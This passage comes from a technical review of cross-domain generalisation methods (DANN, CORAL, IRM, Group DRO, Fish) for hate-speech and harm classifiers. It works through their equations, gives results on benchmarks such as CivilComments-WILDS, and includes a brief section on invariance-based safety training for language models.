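None of this directly measures detection in a working agent. Akinrele and Gowda warn that detectors tested on conversational prompts may face quite different text in retrieved documents and tool outputs. LinguaGuardBench contains agents' actions, but it varies the language of the request and not the kind of tool or task.

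### Hate speech across platforms and styles

Hateful posts attack different groups and use different wording from one social media platform to another. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers trained on one dataset or platform did poorly on another because they relied on features specific to their training data.

Moderation can create differences between platforms. Zhao and colleagues argue that users adapt to a platform's rules and may replace open abuse with sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language to avoid removal. Hate on a stricter platform may therefore be mostly implicit, unlike the open abuse a classifier was trained on.

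Researchers studied the change in style between explicit and implicit hate by training classifiers on one and testing them on the other, in both directions. They used two datasets from Twitter, one from several platforms and one synthetic. The experiment isolates one way platforms often differ, but it doesn't measure transfer between named platforms.

Their method, CADET, divides a model's representation of a post into parts meant to capture the writer's intent, the target, the style and the context, and predicts hate from the intent part alone. During training, it switches the style part between explicit and implicit and penalises the classifier if its prediction changes. The table compares CADET with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa and with HateWATCH, an earlier method also based on causal ideas.

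| F1 | RoBERTa | HateWATCH | CADET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Trained on explicit, tested on implicit** | | | |
| IsHate (several platforms) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (Twitter) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| AbuseEval (Twitter) | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate (synthetic) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| **Trained on implicit, tested on explicit** | | | |
| IsHate (several platforms) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
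| Implicit Hate Corpus (Twitter) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AbuseEval (Twitter) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DynaHate (synthetic) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

CADET has the highest score in every row, but the scores can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues call them macro-F1, yet they match the ordinary F1 for the hateful class, which is high for a classifier that flags everything when most posts are hateful. RoBERTa's recall on implicit hate in AbuseEval was 1.00 and its precision was 0.14, so it probably flagged nearly every post. It probably did the same on IsHate, where its recall was also 1.00, but there it scored 0.82.

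Zhao and colleagues attribute these errors to reliance on surface features such as slurs. This explanation fits the first test badly, because a classifier that relied on slurs should miss implicit hate instead of flagging everything. In the reverse test on AbuseEval, RoBERTa missed about half of the explicit hate, which fits the explanation only if implicit hate has surface features of its own. The proportion of hateful posts in the training data may explain the errors better.

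It is also unclear how much of CADET's advantage comes from its causal design. The researchers tested the model with parts of its training objective removed, apparently on the AbuseEval test with explicit hate, since the full model's F1 of 0.99 matches its score there. Removing only the penalty for changing the prediction when the style changes lowered F1 to 0.75. But removing that penalty and six other terms, including those that separate intent from target, style and context, lowered it only to 0.89. That is still far above RoBERTa's 0.65, so something else must account for much of the gain. CADET's training balanced hateful and harmless posts, which may explain part of it.

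In a more controlled test, GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets in an implicit style, and human reviewers kept the 375 rewrites that preserved the original meaning. Among classifiers trained only on explicit hate, CADET scored 0.76, HateWATCH 0.68 and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive text, 0.56. The drop is easier to attribute to style because the rewrites keep the same intent and target. But all 375 posts are hateful, so the test doesn't measure how often the classifiers would flag harmless sarcasm. GPT-4 also wrote every post, so the set may leave out codes that only the users of one platform know.

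## Methods that look for features shared by all domains

CADET, the hate-speech classifier described above, is designed to ignore a post's style. Machine-learning researchers had already developed general methods with a similar aim, mostly for image recognition. These methods train a classifier on several domains and push it towards features that all the domains share. Alignment methods make the classifier's internal representations look alike across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps only features for which a single classifier is optimal in every domain. A harm confined to one domain tends to violate the assumptions behind both approaches.

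### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced DANN, the best-known alignment method, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They designed it for domain adaptation in which the source domain has labelled examples and the target domain has only unlabelled ones.

The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each text into a list of numbers, the representation. A label predictor uses the representation to predict whether the text is harmful. A domain classifier uses the same representation to predict which domain the text came from. If θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the weights of these three parts, L_y is the label predictor's loss on the source data and L_d is the domain classifier's loss on both domains, the objective is:

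E = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

Training adjusts θ_f and θ_y to make E small and θ_d to make it large. Because of the minus sign, adjusting θ_d to increase E makes the domain classifier more accurate. The number λ sets how much weight alignment gets relative to predicting the labels.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes representations for some labelled source texts and some unlabelled target texts.
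2. The label predictor classifies the source texts, and the domain classifier classifies all of them.
3. The training program updates the three sets of weights, with a learning rate μ:

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

The first two updates make the label predictor and the domain classifier better at their tasks. The third changes the features so that they help the label predictor but make the domains harder to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass, so ordinary training software can make all three updates.

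The distance between two domains can be estimated from the error rate ε of a classifier trained to tell them apart:

distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance between two domains is 0 if a classifier can only guess which domain an example comes from, and 2 if it never makes a mistake. In Jung and van der Plas's experiment with English and French, the distance between the languages was 0.46 after balanced training and 1.71 after skewed training. DANN is designed to reduce this distance to 0.

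DANN is based on a theorem that gives an upper bound on the error in the target domain. Apart from terms for sampling error, the bound is the sum of the source error, the distance between the domains, and the lowest combined error that any one classifier could achieve on both. DANN reduces the first two and assumes the third is small. Its invariance assumption is that some representation has the same distribution in every domain and lets one rule label the texts correctly in all of them.

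Ganin and colleagues illustrated DANN with points forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target data had the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified all of them correctly. They also reported gains on product reviews and images. An important feature of the crescent example is that each class made up half of both domains.

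### CORAL

CORAL (correlation alignment) needs no domain classifier. It compares how the features vary together in each domain. The version in *Deep CORAL* (2016) does this with the activations of a neural network. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the loss as:

L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

Here d is the number of features, and C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target data. The double bars mean subtracting one matrix from the other, squaring every entry and adding up the squares. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 in the source and 0.2 in the target. The matrices differ by 0.6 in two entries, so the loss is (0.36 + 0.36)/16 = 0.045.

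At each training step, the program computes both matrices from a batch of source texts and a batch of target texts, then adds the CORAL loss to the classification loss. *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) explains that a developer can apply the CORAL loss at several layers, each with its own weight λ. Like DANN, CORAL needs no labels for the target texts.

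CORAL's invariance assumption is that a rule learned in one domain will work in the other once the features vary together in the same way in both. Matching covariances is a looser requirement than matching whole distributions, and *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method may miss more complex structure in the data.

### What alignment does to a confined harm

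Suppose 10% of the texts in domain A and 0.5% of those in domain B are harmful. Suppose also that alignment works perfectly, so the representations have the same distribution in both domains. The classifier's decision depends only on the representation, so it must flag the same share of texts, q, in A and B.

If a classifier made no errors, the share it flags would equal the harm rate. Each missed text lowers the flagged share and each false alarm raises it. The error rate, meaning the share of all texts that the classifier gets wrong, is therefore at least the gap between the flagged share and the harm rate:

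error in A + error in B ≥ |10% − q| + |q − 0.5%| ≥ 9.5%

The table shows the best possible outcome for several values of q.

| Share flagged in both | Lowest error in A | Lowest error in B | Sum | Best possible result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5 | No harm caught |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 0% | 9.5 | Recall of 5% in A |
| 5% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5 | Recall of 50% in A; 90% of flags in B false |
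| 10% | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5 | Recall of 100% in A; 95% of flags in B false |

A classifier that never flags anything has a combined error of 10.5 points, so with perfect alignment the error can be at most one point lower. An ordinary classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% in both domains would have a combined error of 2.9 points. It would flag 9.9% of the texts in A and 1.4% of those in B, a difference that perfect alignment rules out.

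If the harm never occurs in B, the floor is 10 points, the same as the error from never flagging anything. So for a harm completely confined to one domain, no classifier built on perfectly aligned representations can make fewer total errors than one that flags nothing, whichever domain has the labels.

Alignment is imperfect in practice, which lowers the floor, but only to the extent that the domains still differ. If the flagged shares can be up to 5 points apart, the floor falls from 9.5 to 4.5 points.

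Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound of this kind:

error in A + error in B ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(representations))²

Each d is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The first compares the harm rates in the two domains, and the second the representations. The bound holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. With harm rates of 10% and 0.5% and perfect alignment, it gives a floor of about 2.0 points. That is much lower than 9.5, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. But it leads to the same conclusion that if harm rates differ, better alignment eventually means more errors. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms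 that align representations while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" in this situation.

Equal harm rates don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the source data are numbers between −1 and 0 and the target data are numbers between 1 and 2. The upper half of the source and the lower half of the target belong to the positive class (call it harmful). A rule that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both sets correctly. If an alignment method shifts both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1, their distributions match perfectly, but the harmful source numbers coincide with the harmless target ones. Any rule's error rates on the source and target then sum to 100%. In the same way, an alignment method without target labels could match harmful texts in Swahili with harmless ones in English.

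Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between sets of handwritten and printed digit images that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target set rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, even as training accuracy on the source set kept rising. The experiment doesn't prove that the unequal proportions caused the decline, though artificially unbalanced datasets gave similar results. A developer without labels for the target images would not have seen the decline.

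CORAL is less severe because matching covariances doesn't force the classifier to flag equal shares of texts in each domain. But harm rates also affect covariances. If the average harmful and harmless representations are a distance m apart, that separation adds h(1 − h)m² to the variance along the line between them, where h is the harm rate. The added variance is 0.09m² in domain A and 0.005m² in domain B, one-eighteenth as much. Training can reduce the CORAL loss by making m smaller, which brings the representations of harmful and harmless texts closer together.

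### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced IRM, a domain generalisation method that needs labelled data from at least two domains. The relationship between the representations and the label has to stay the same across domains, but the representations need not look alike.

IRM treats the classifier as a representation Φ followed by a final classifier w. If R_e(w∘Φ) is the average loss in domain e, the constrained form of IRM is:

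minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: for every training domain e, no other final classifier has a lower R_e on top of Φ than w does

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best prediction for a text is the probability of harm given its representation. The constraint therefore requires each representation to imply the same probability of harm in every domain where it occurs. IRM's invariance assumption is that some features meet this requirement and are enough to classify texts well. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, call the second part of this assumption "sufficiency".

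The constrained problem is very hard to solve, because testing any representation means finding the best final classifier for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes w at 1, a plain number that multiplies the classifier's score, and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

In each training step, the program computes the loss for each domain. It then calculates how fast that loss would change if every score were multiplied by a number slightly above or below 1. This derivative is 0 if the classifier is optimal for the domain, because no such rescaling would lower the loss. The program squares the derivative, multiplies it by λ and adds the result to the loss before updating Φ.

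Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM works for linear models under certain conditions. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), a predictor that satisfies the constraint in the training domains under those conditions also satisfies it in all other domains, if the training domains are diverse enough.

The original demonstration of invariant risk minimization (IRM) used coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour was strongly correlated with the label in both training domains, though more strongly in one than the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test domain. There, empirical risk minimization (ERM) was 17% accurate and IRM was 66.9% accurate. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that used only the digit's shape could be right at most about 75% of the time.

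### What IRM does to a confined harm

Consider a threatening phrase that appears in 50% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones, in both domain A and domain B. It is a good feature and means the same thing everywhere. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a text with the phrase is harmful:

odds after finding the phrase = 50 × odds before

In domain A, where 10% of texts are harmful, this feature raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of 85%. In domain B, where 0.5% are harmful, it raises them from 1:199 to 50:199, a probability of 20%. The best classifiers for the two domains therefore give the same text different probabilities, so a representation consisting of this feature violates IRM's constraint, even though only the harm rate differs between the domains.

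IRMv1 penalises the feature too. If the domains are the same size, a classifier trained on both with ERM gives texts with the phrase a 73% probability of harm and all other texts 2.7%. These probabilities are too low for A and too high for B, and the derivatives in the penalty are about +0.08 and −0.08. With λ = 100, the penalty is 1.29, which brings the total to 1.57 when added to the classifier's loss of 0.28. A useless classifier that gives every text a 50% probability has a lower total of 1.39. This is all loss, because its scores are all 0 and multiplying them doesn't change the loss, so the penalty is zero.

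If the representation also reveals the domain, the constraint allows different predictions for the same phrase in different domains. Suppose A contains only Swahili texts and B only English ones. "Swahili text with the phrase" and "English text with the phrase" are then different representations, and a single final classifier can give 85% to one and 20% to the other. But the constraint also allows the language shortcut. In the earlier Swahili example, a classifier that predicted from language alone would have an IRMv1 penalty of almost zero.

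IRM therefore rejects a good feature if the representation hides the language, and permits everything that ERM would learn, including the shortcut, if the representation reveals it. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier argument that IRM has an advantage over ERM only when the domains' distributions overlap significantly. Texts in two languages hardly overlap unless the representation hides the language.

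A slur that never occurs in English is an exception, because nothing in the English data would lead IRM to discard it. But a classifier can learn the slur only from labelled examples in the language where it occurs, and a classifier trained with ERM could learn it from the same examples.

### Balancing the classes

Both problems come from unequal harm rates. A developer can remove the inequality by weighting the examples so that harmful and harmless texts count equally within each domain, as in Jung and van der Plas's formula. Finding the phrase then raises the odds of harm from 1:1 to 50:1, a 98% probability, in both domains, so the feature passes IRM's test. Balancing the data in the same way before aligning it also removes the floor on the combined error, because the harm rates no longer differ.

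The other fix is to align features across domains separately for each class, so that harmful texts look alike in every domain and so do harmless ones. The classifier would then have the same recall and false-positive rate in every domain, but it could still flag more texts where harm is more common.

Both methods require harmful examples in every domain, but a harm confined to one domain has few or none in the others. If 5 of 1,000 texts in domain B are harmful, each of the 5 gets a weight of 100, while each harmless text gets about 0.5. One text wrongly labelled harmful would then count as much as 199 harmless texts. If B has no harmful examples, there are none to weight or align.

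English examples of other harms can balance the classes if the label is just "harmful". But aligning caste abuse in Hindi with threats in English relies on the two having useful features in common. A caste slur and a threat may both express hostility towards a person, and that feature could transfer, but an indirect reference to someone's caste might have only the label in common with a threat.

### A test on toxic comments

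*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of IRM on toxicity classification, a task close to harm detection. The study used comments on online news articles from the Civil Comments dataset, where about 28% of comments about Black people were toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. A classifier could therefore learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

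The researchers built two training domains and a test domain of equal size for each of four demographic groups. In every domain, half the comments were toxic and half were about the group, but the link between the two varied. Among comments about the group, 80% were toxic in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. The researchers trained two logistic regressions on numerical summaries of the comments, one with ERM and one with IRMv1. The table shows accuracy on comments held out from training, averaged over ten runs.

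| Comments about | ERM, training domains | IRM, training domains | ERM, test domain | IRM, test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with mental illness or learning disabilities | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

Each row also includes an equal number of comments that are not about the group. IRM did better than ERM in the test domain for three of the groups and made no real difference for the fourth. Even these gains look modest compared with the 50% accuracy of random guessing. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier that ignored the group could have reached about 80% accuracy.

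Adragna and colleagues found that IRM made the classifier rely less on whether a comment was about Black people. The average gap in the rates of false alarms and misses between these comments and others was 49.6 points with ERM and 29.8 with IRM. When they gave the classifiers direct information about which comments were about Black people, accuracy in the test domain fell by 9.4 points with ERM and 2.1 with IRM.

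The "invariant" feature that IRM found was probably comment length. To test this, the researchers represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for the words' meanings. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. IRM's accuracy in the test domain, averaged over the four groups, was 62.3% with sums but 50.0%, no better than guessing, with averages. ERM's accuracy with averages was 12.0%.

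This evidence is indirect. Averaging also makes the numbers much smaller than the group indicator added to each comment, and the regression penalised large weights. The classifier may have neglected the text for that reason rather than because length was missing. But if length was the feature, it illustrates a basic weakness of the method, because length predicted toxicity in all the domains without causing it. Adragna and colleagues warn that length would probably work less well as a predictor on Twitter, where posts have a strict length limit.

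The set-up was also much easier for IRM than a confined harm would be, because half the comments in every domain were toxic. Real harm rates differ between domains, and in the earlier example this changes the probability of harm implied by a good feature from 85% to 20%. The probability implied by the shortcut that IRM was supposed to discard changed much less between the training domains, from 80% to 90%. On unbalanced data, IRM could easily penalize a good feature more than a shortcut. Every domain also contained comments that contradicted the shortcut, whereas the harmful examples of a confined harm all come from one domain.

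For each method, the researchers drew 50 random candidates for training settings such as λ, then chose among them partly by accuracy in the test domain. They disclose this and tuned ERM the same way. A developer preparing for an unknown domain couldn't choose settings this way, because they couldn't measure accuracy in that domain.

### Limits of IRMv1

IRMv1 can fail even when the assumptions behind IRM hold. Choraria and colleagues summarise two theoretical results. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that a classifier can come close to the best IRMv1 solution and match IRM on the training domains, yet do no better than ERM on very different domains. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances because it only approximates IRM's constrained problem.

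The threatening phrase shows how much the two versions can differ. A classifier could give texts with the phrase a 98.9% probability of harm and all other texts 47.6%. Both figures are badly wrong in both domains, since the correct ones are 85% and 5% in A, and 20% and 0.3% in B. The constrained form of IRM would reject this classifier, but the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero because it measures only whether multiplying all the scores by the same number would help. Here the harm of changing one score cancels out the benefit of changing the other.

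Choraria and colleagues also cite a comparison in which carefully tuned ERM often beat IRM and other methods across several benchmarks. A later section describes a similar comparison for DANN on prompt-attack detectors.

### Partial invariance

Choraria and colleagues (2021) argue that invariance across all domains is sometimes the wrong goal. They give the example of ethnic community forums, where some expressions have a particular meaning only within the community. If IRM discards those features because their meaning changes elsewhere, hate-speech detection should get worse. This was a prediction, since the paper's main experiments used artificial data.

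The 2023 paper makes the argument precise with a simple model. The outcome y depends on two causes, x₁ and x₂:

y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise

In some domains c is 1, and in others it is −1. IRM keeps only x₁, because x₂ pushes the outcome in opposite directions in the two kinds of domain. But x₂ is very informative when c is known. Partial invariance groups domains that have the same c and applies IRM within each group, so the classifier can use both causes and still exclude a third variable that is only a consequence of y.

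Choraria and colleagues tested two versions of partial invariance. One trains only on domains similar to the target, while the other trains on all the data but applies the invariance penalty only to the similar domains. In one test, they predicted the prices of houses built after 1970 from older houses, treating each decade as a domain. The average squared error was 0.522 with IRM on all the older decades and 0.427 with partial invariance on those from 1930 onwards. ERM on the same later decades had an error of 0.431, so nearly all the improvement came from choosing more relevant data. In a test on labelling terms in scientific papers, accuracy was 79.5% with IRM, 81.2% with the best version of partial invariance and 80.0% with ERM. None of their experiments involved detecting harm.

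Bokaei and colleagues group languages into clusters, which is similar to partial invariance but without the invariance penalty. Both approaches depend on knowing which domains belong together. Choraria and colleagues note that without this knowledge, the computation needed to search for the right division grows exponentially with the number of domains. If a harm appears in only one domain, the right group may contain just that domain, and partial invariance is then the same as ordinary training on whatever local examples exist.

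### Invariance in safety training

Researchers have recently begun to use invariance when training language models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's own behaviour rather than producing a harm classifier, but the same problems can arise. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats different ways of phrasing a request as domains. A model should refuse a dangerous request whether it comes as a plain question, a multiple-choice item or a role-play.

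They first tried V-REx, an existing method related to IRM. It adds a penalty for differences in loss between domains:

loss = average of R_c + λ × variance of R_c

The penalty shrinks if the model improves where it does badly, but also if it gets worse where it does well. To prevent the second outcome, Wang and colleagues developed Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). They chose formats that a program can grade reliably, such as multiple choice, as anchors. The penalty for the other formats is:

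Σ_c (R_c − R_anchor)²

During each update, the program treats R_anchor as a fixed number, so the penalty does not directly push the model to get worse on the anchors.

The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. A request counts as a success only if the model handles every version of it correctly. The new prompts came from different models and procedures than the training prompts.

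| Training method | Familiar kinds of prompts | New kinds of prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6% | 60.8% |

V-REx made the model less consistent even on familiar prompts, while AIR made it much more consistent on new ones. A second reinforcement-learning method produced the same pattern.

V-REx would also cause a problem for a harm classifier when harm rates differ between domains. A classifier that predicts only each domain's harm rate has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.33 in a domain where 10% of texts are harmful and 0.03 where 0.5% are. V-REx would penalise this difference even though shortcuts didn't cause it, and the classifier could reduce the penalty by getting worse in the second domain. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, doesn't penalise a classifier for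 doing better on other groups.

AIR avoids the problem of unequal harm rates because Wang and colleagues wrote every request in all the formats, so each domain contains the same harms in the same proportions. The results are good evidence that invariance can help with a harm that appears in every domain in different wording, but they don't test harms that appear in only one domain.

Two other methods transfer safety training between languages by aligning representations. *LASA* (2026) applies the training at a point in the model where sentences with the same meaning have similar representations regardless of language. It reports particularly strong gains in low-resource languages that the safety training did not cover. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses a few sample queries to map harmful requests in low-resource languages onto the activation patterns that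 lead to safe answers in languages such as English.

The second method maps harmful requests specifically, so it is closer to aligning within a class than to DANN. It requires harmful requests in the low-resource language, but not equal harm rates. Both methods depend on what the model has learned about safety in high-resource languages, so they may do little for local code words.

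## Training for the group with the highest error

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training data into groups and trains the classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It does this without looking for features that all domains share. A rare harm can then count as much as a common one if it has its own group with enough examples.

### How Group DRO works

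Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the method in large neural networks. If θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L_g for its average loss on the training examples in group g, Group DRO solves:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

For two languages, a developer might divide the texts into four groups, with harmful and harmless texts in each language grouped separately. A classifier that flags every Swahili text has a very high loss on harmless Swahili texts, so Group DRO moves training away from that shortcut, however few of those harmless texts there are.

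Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. A training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a group at random and draws an example from it.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It updates the classifier to reduce the loss on the example, with a step size proportional to q_g.

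Groups with high losses gain weight and so have more influence on the classifier. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to training time.

Group DRO assumes that the new domain will be some mixture of the training groups. The average loss on a mixture can't exceed the highest loss in any group, so lowering that maximum lowers the limit on the average loss for every possible mixture. But this limit holds only if the distribution within each group stays fixed, an assumption that *ProME* (2026) states explicitly.

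*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) points out that the method also needs a group label for every training example. Software can label the language of a text, but labelling the type of harm takes people who recognise it. Suppose language B has 2,000 harmful texts and only 12 involve a local code. If all 2,000 form one group, a loss of 3 on each of the 12 adds 0.018 to the group's average. Group DRO would barely increase the group's weight, because averaging hides the missed harm as it does in a pooled score.

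### Methods that use errors, losses or gradients

*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method that needs no group labels for the training data, though a developer may still need some for a small validation set. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier with regularisation, which limits how closely it can fit the data. The developer then trains a second classifier on the same data, giving more weight to the examples that the first one got wrong.

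This method also assumes that the new domain will contain the same groups in different proportions, and that the first classifier's mistakes show which groups it classifies poorly. Those mistakes will include mislabelled texts as well as rare harms. And if the first classifier memorises the whole training set, it makes no mistakes on it, so no texts get extra weight.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) introduces risk extrapolation, which trains a classifier for domains more extreme than any mixture of the training domains. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.2 in domain A and 0.5 in domain B. The worst case for Group DRO is 0.5. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains that REx also allows negative weights on the domain losses. With weights of −1 for A and 2 for B, the loss is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, as if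 a new domain differed from A in the same way as B does, but twice as much.

V-REx, the practical version described earlier, penalises the variance of the losses because this is easier to optimise. It assumes that the new domain will differ in ways indicated by the differences between the training domains. A harm that first appears in the new domain may not follow that pattern.

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, compare gradients instead of losses. A gradient shows how each parameter affects the loss, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If G_i is the gradient in domain i, the objective is:

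average loss − γ × average of G_i · G_j over all pairs of domains

When G_i · G_j is positive, a small training step that helps in one domain also helps in the other. Optimising this objective directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Shi and colleagues developed an approximation called Fish. It copies the classifier, trains the copy on one batch from each domain in random order, and then moves the original classifier's weights part of the way towards the copy's.

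In a small artificial example, ERM relied on features whose meaning changed between domains. Its accuracy was 97% in training and 57% in a new domain, while Fish had 93% in both. Fish is based on the assumption that whatever improves the classifier in several training domains will also work in the next one. This does little to help detect a slur that occurs in only one domain, because the other domains contain no examples of it.

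### Results on CivilComments-WILDS

The standard test of these methods on harmful text is CivilComments-WILDS, which contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic. Koh and colleagues defined 16 groups, a toxic and a non-toxic group for comments mentioning each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and some comments belong to no group.

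Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the 16. For a toxic group, accuracy is recall, and for a harmless one it is 100% minus the false-positive rate. These are the results for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and harmless comments sampled equally | 89.8% | 69.2% |
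| Group DRO with two groups (toxic, harmless) | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO with four groups (also split by whether the comment mentions Black people) | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points over ERM, but balancing toxic and harmless comments achieved all but 0.8 points of that gain, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Much of the improvement may come from flagging more comments overall, because ERM did worst on toxic comments, which are a minority of the data. Lowering ERM's threshold might have had a similar effect.

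The classifiers also still mislabeled harmless comments as toxic more often when the comments mentioned certain identities. With two-group Group DRO, the false-positive rate was 27.8% for comments that mention Black people and 7.4% for those that mention Christians. Adding the split by mentions of Black people slightly improved results for those groups but worsened them for others, including harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

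Fish reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 58.1% in Shi and colleagues' own ERM run. They emphasise that Fish needed no special sampling for this dataset. But the published algorithm takes one batch from every domain in each round, which gives small domains more influence than they have in ERM. Some of the gain may therefore come from balancing the data rather than matching gradients.

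Work from 2026 shows little sign of a large advance since then. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves out tests in which only the group proportions change, because existing methods perform about equally well on them and further tuning doesn't help. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), the new method has a worst-group accuracy of 59.7% on CivilComments, compared with 57.7% for DRO. The new method's score is 3.7 points above ERM in the table but about 10 points below Group DRO.

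*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Its best method beats ERM by 49.4 points on the worst of the 16 groups and loses 6.3 points of average accuracy. ERM's worst-group accuracy must therefore have been 50.6% or less, below the 56.0% that Koh and colleagues measured. Because the baselines differ, the gains can't be ranked against each other.

### Eight groups or sixteen

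Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, report an average accuracy of 94.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% for a multilingual model built for Google's toxicity classifier. They compare the worst-group accuracy with the 56.0% and 70.0% that Koh and colleagues obtained with ERM and Group DRO. However, the 82.6% is the lowest accuracy across eight groups, one per identity, each containing both toxic and harmless comments.

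A classifier that never flags anything has a worst-group accuracy of 0% over 16 groups, because it misses every toxic comment. Over eight groups, its worst-group accuracy is 68.5%, because 3,335 of the 4,872 test comments that mention Black people are harmless, the lowest share for any identity.

The two-group version of Group DRO also scores higher when evaluated on eight groups. Combining its published accuracies for toxic and harmless comments raises its lowest group accuracy from about 69% to 74.5%, which reduces the Perspective model's lead from more than 13 points to about 8. ERM might gain even more, since its errors are concentrated on toxic comments, which are the minority for every identity.

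The eight-group figure is also a poor measure of recall, because a model could miss 55% of the toxic comments that mention Black people and still reach 82.6% accuracy on all comments that mention them. The Perspective model may well be better than DistilBERT, but Lees and colleagues trained it on far more data, including 38 million labelled records, and used no robust optimisation, so its score is not evidence for or against Group DRO.

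### Why the benchmark flatters these methods

Every group in the CivilComments test set also appears in the training data, with many harmful examples. The smallest group, toxic comments about "other religions", has 520 comments in the test set. The training set is twice as large as the test set and has similar proportions, so it should contain about 1,040. All the comments are in English and from one platform, and most were written within a single year.

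The groups also depend on who a comment mentions, not what kind of harm it contains. The same insult can appear in toxic comments about women, Muslims and White people, so a classifier can learn it from one group and recognise it in another. It can't learn a caste slur or a local code word this way, because those terms don't appear in comments about other groups.

The other nine datasets in WILDS involve domains that the training data doesn't cover, such as new hospitals, countries or users. Group DRO scored lower than ERM on all nine, though some of the differences were small. None of these datasets is about harmful text, but the results suggest that the gain on CivilComments depends on having every group in the training data.

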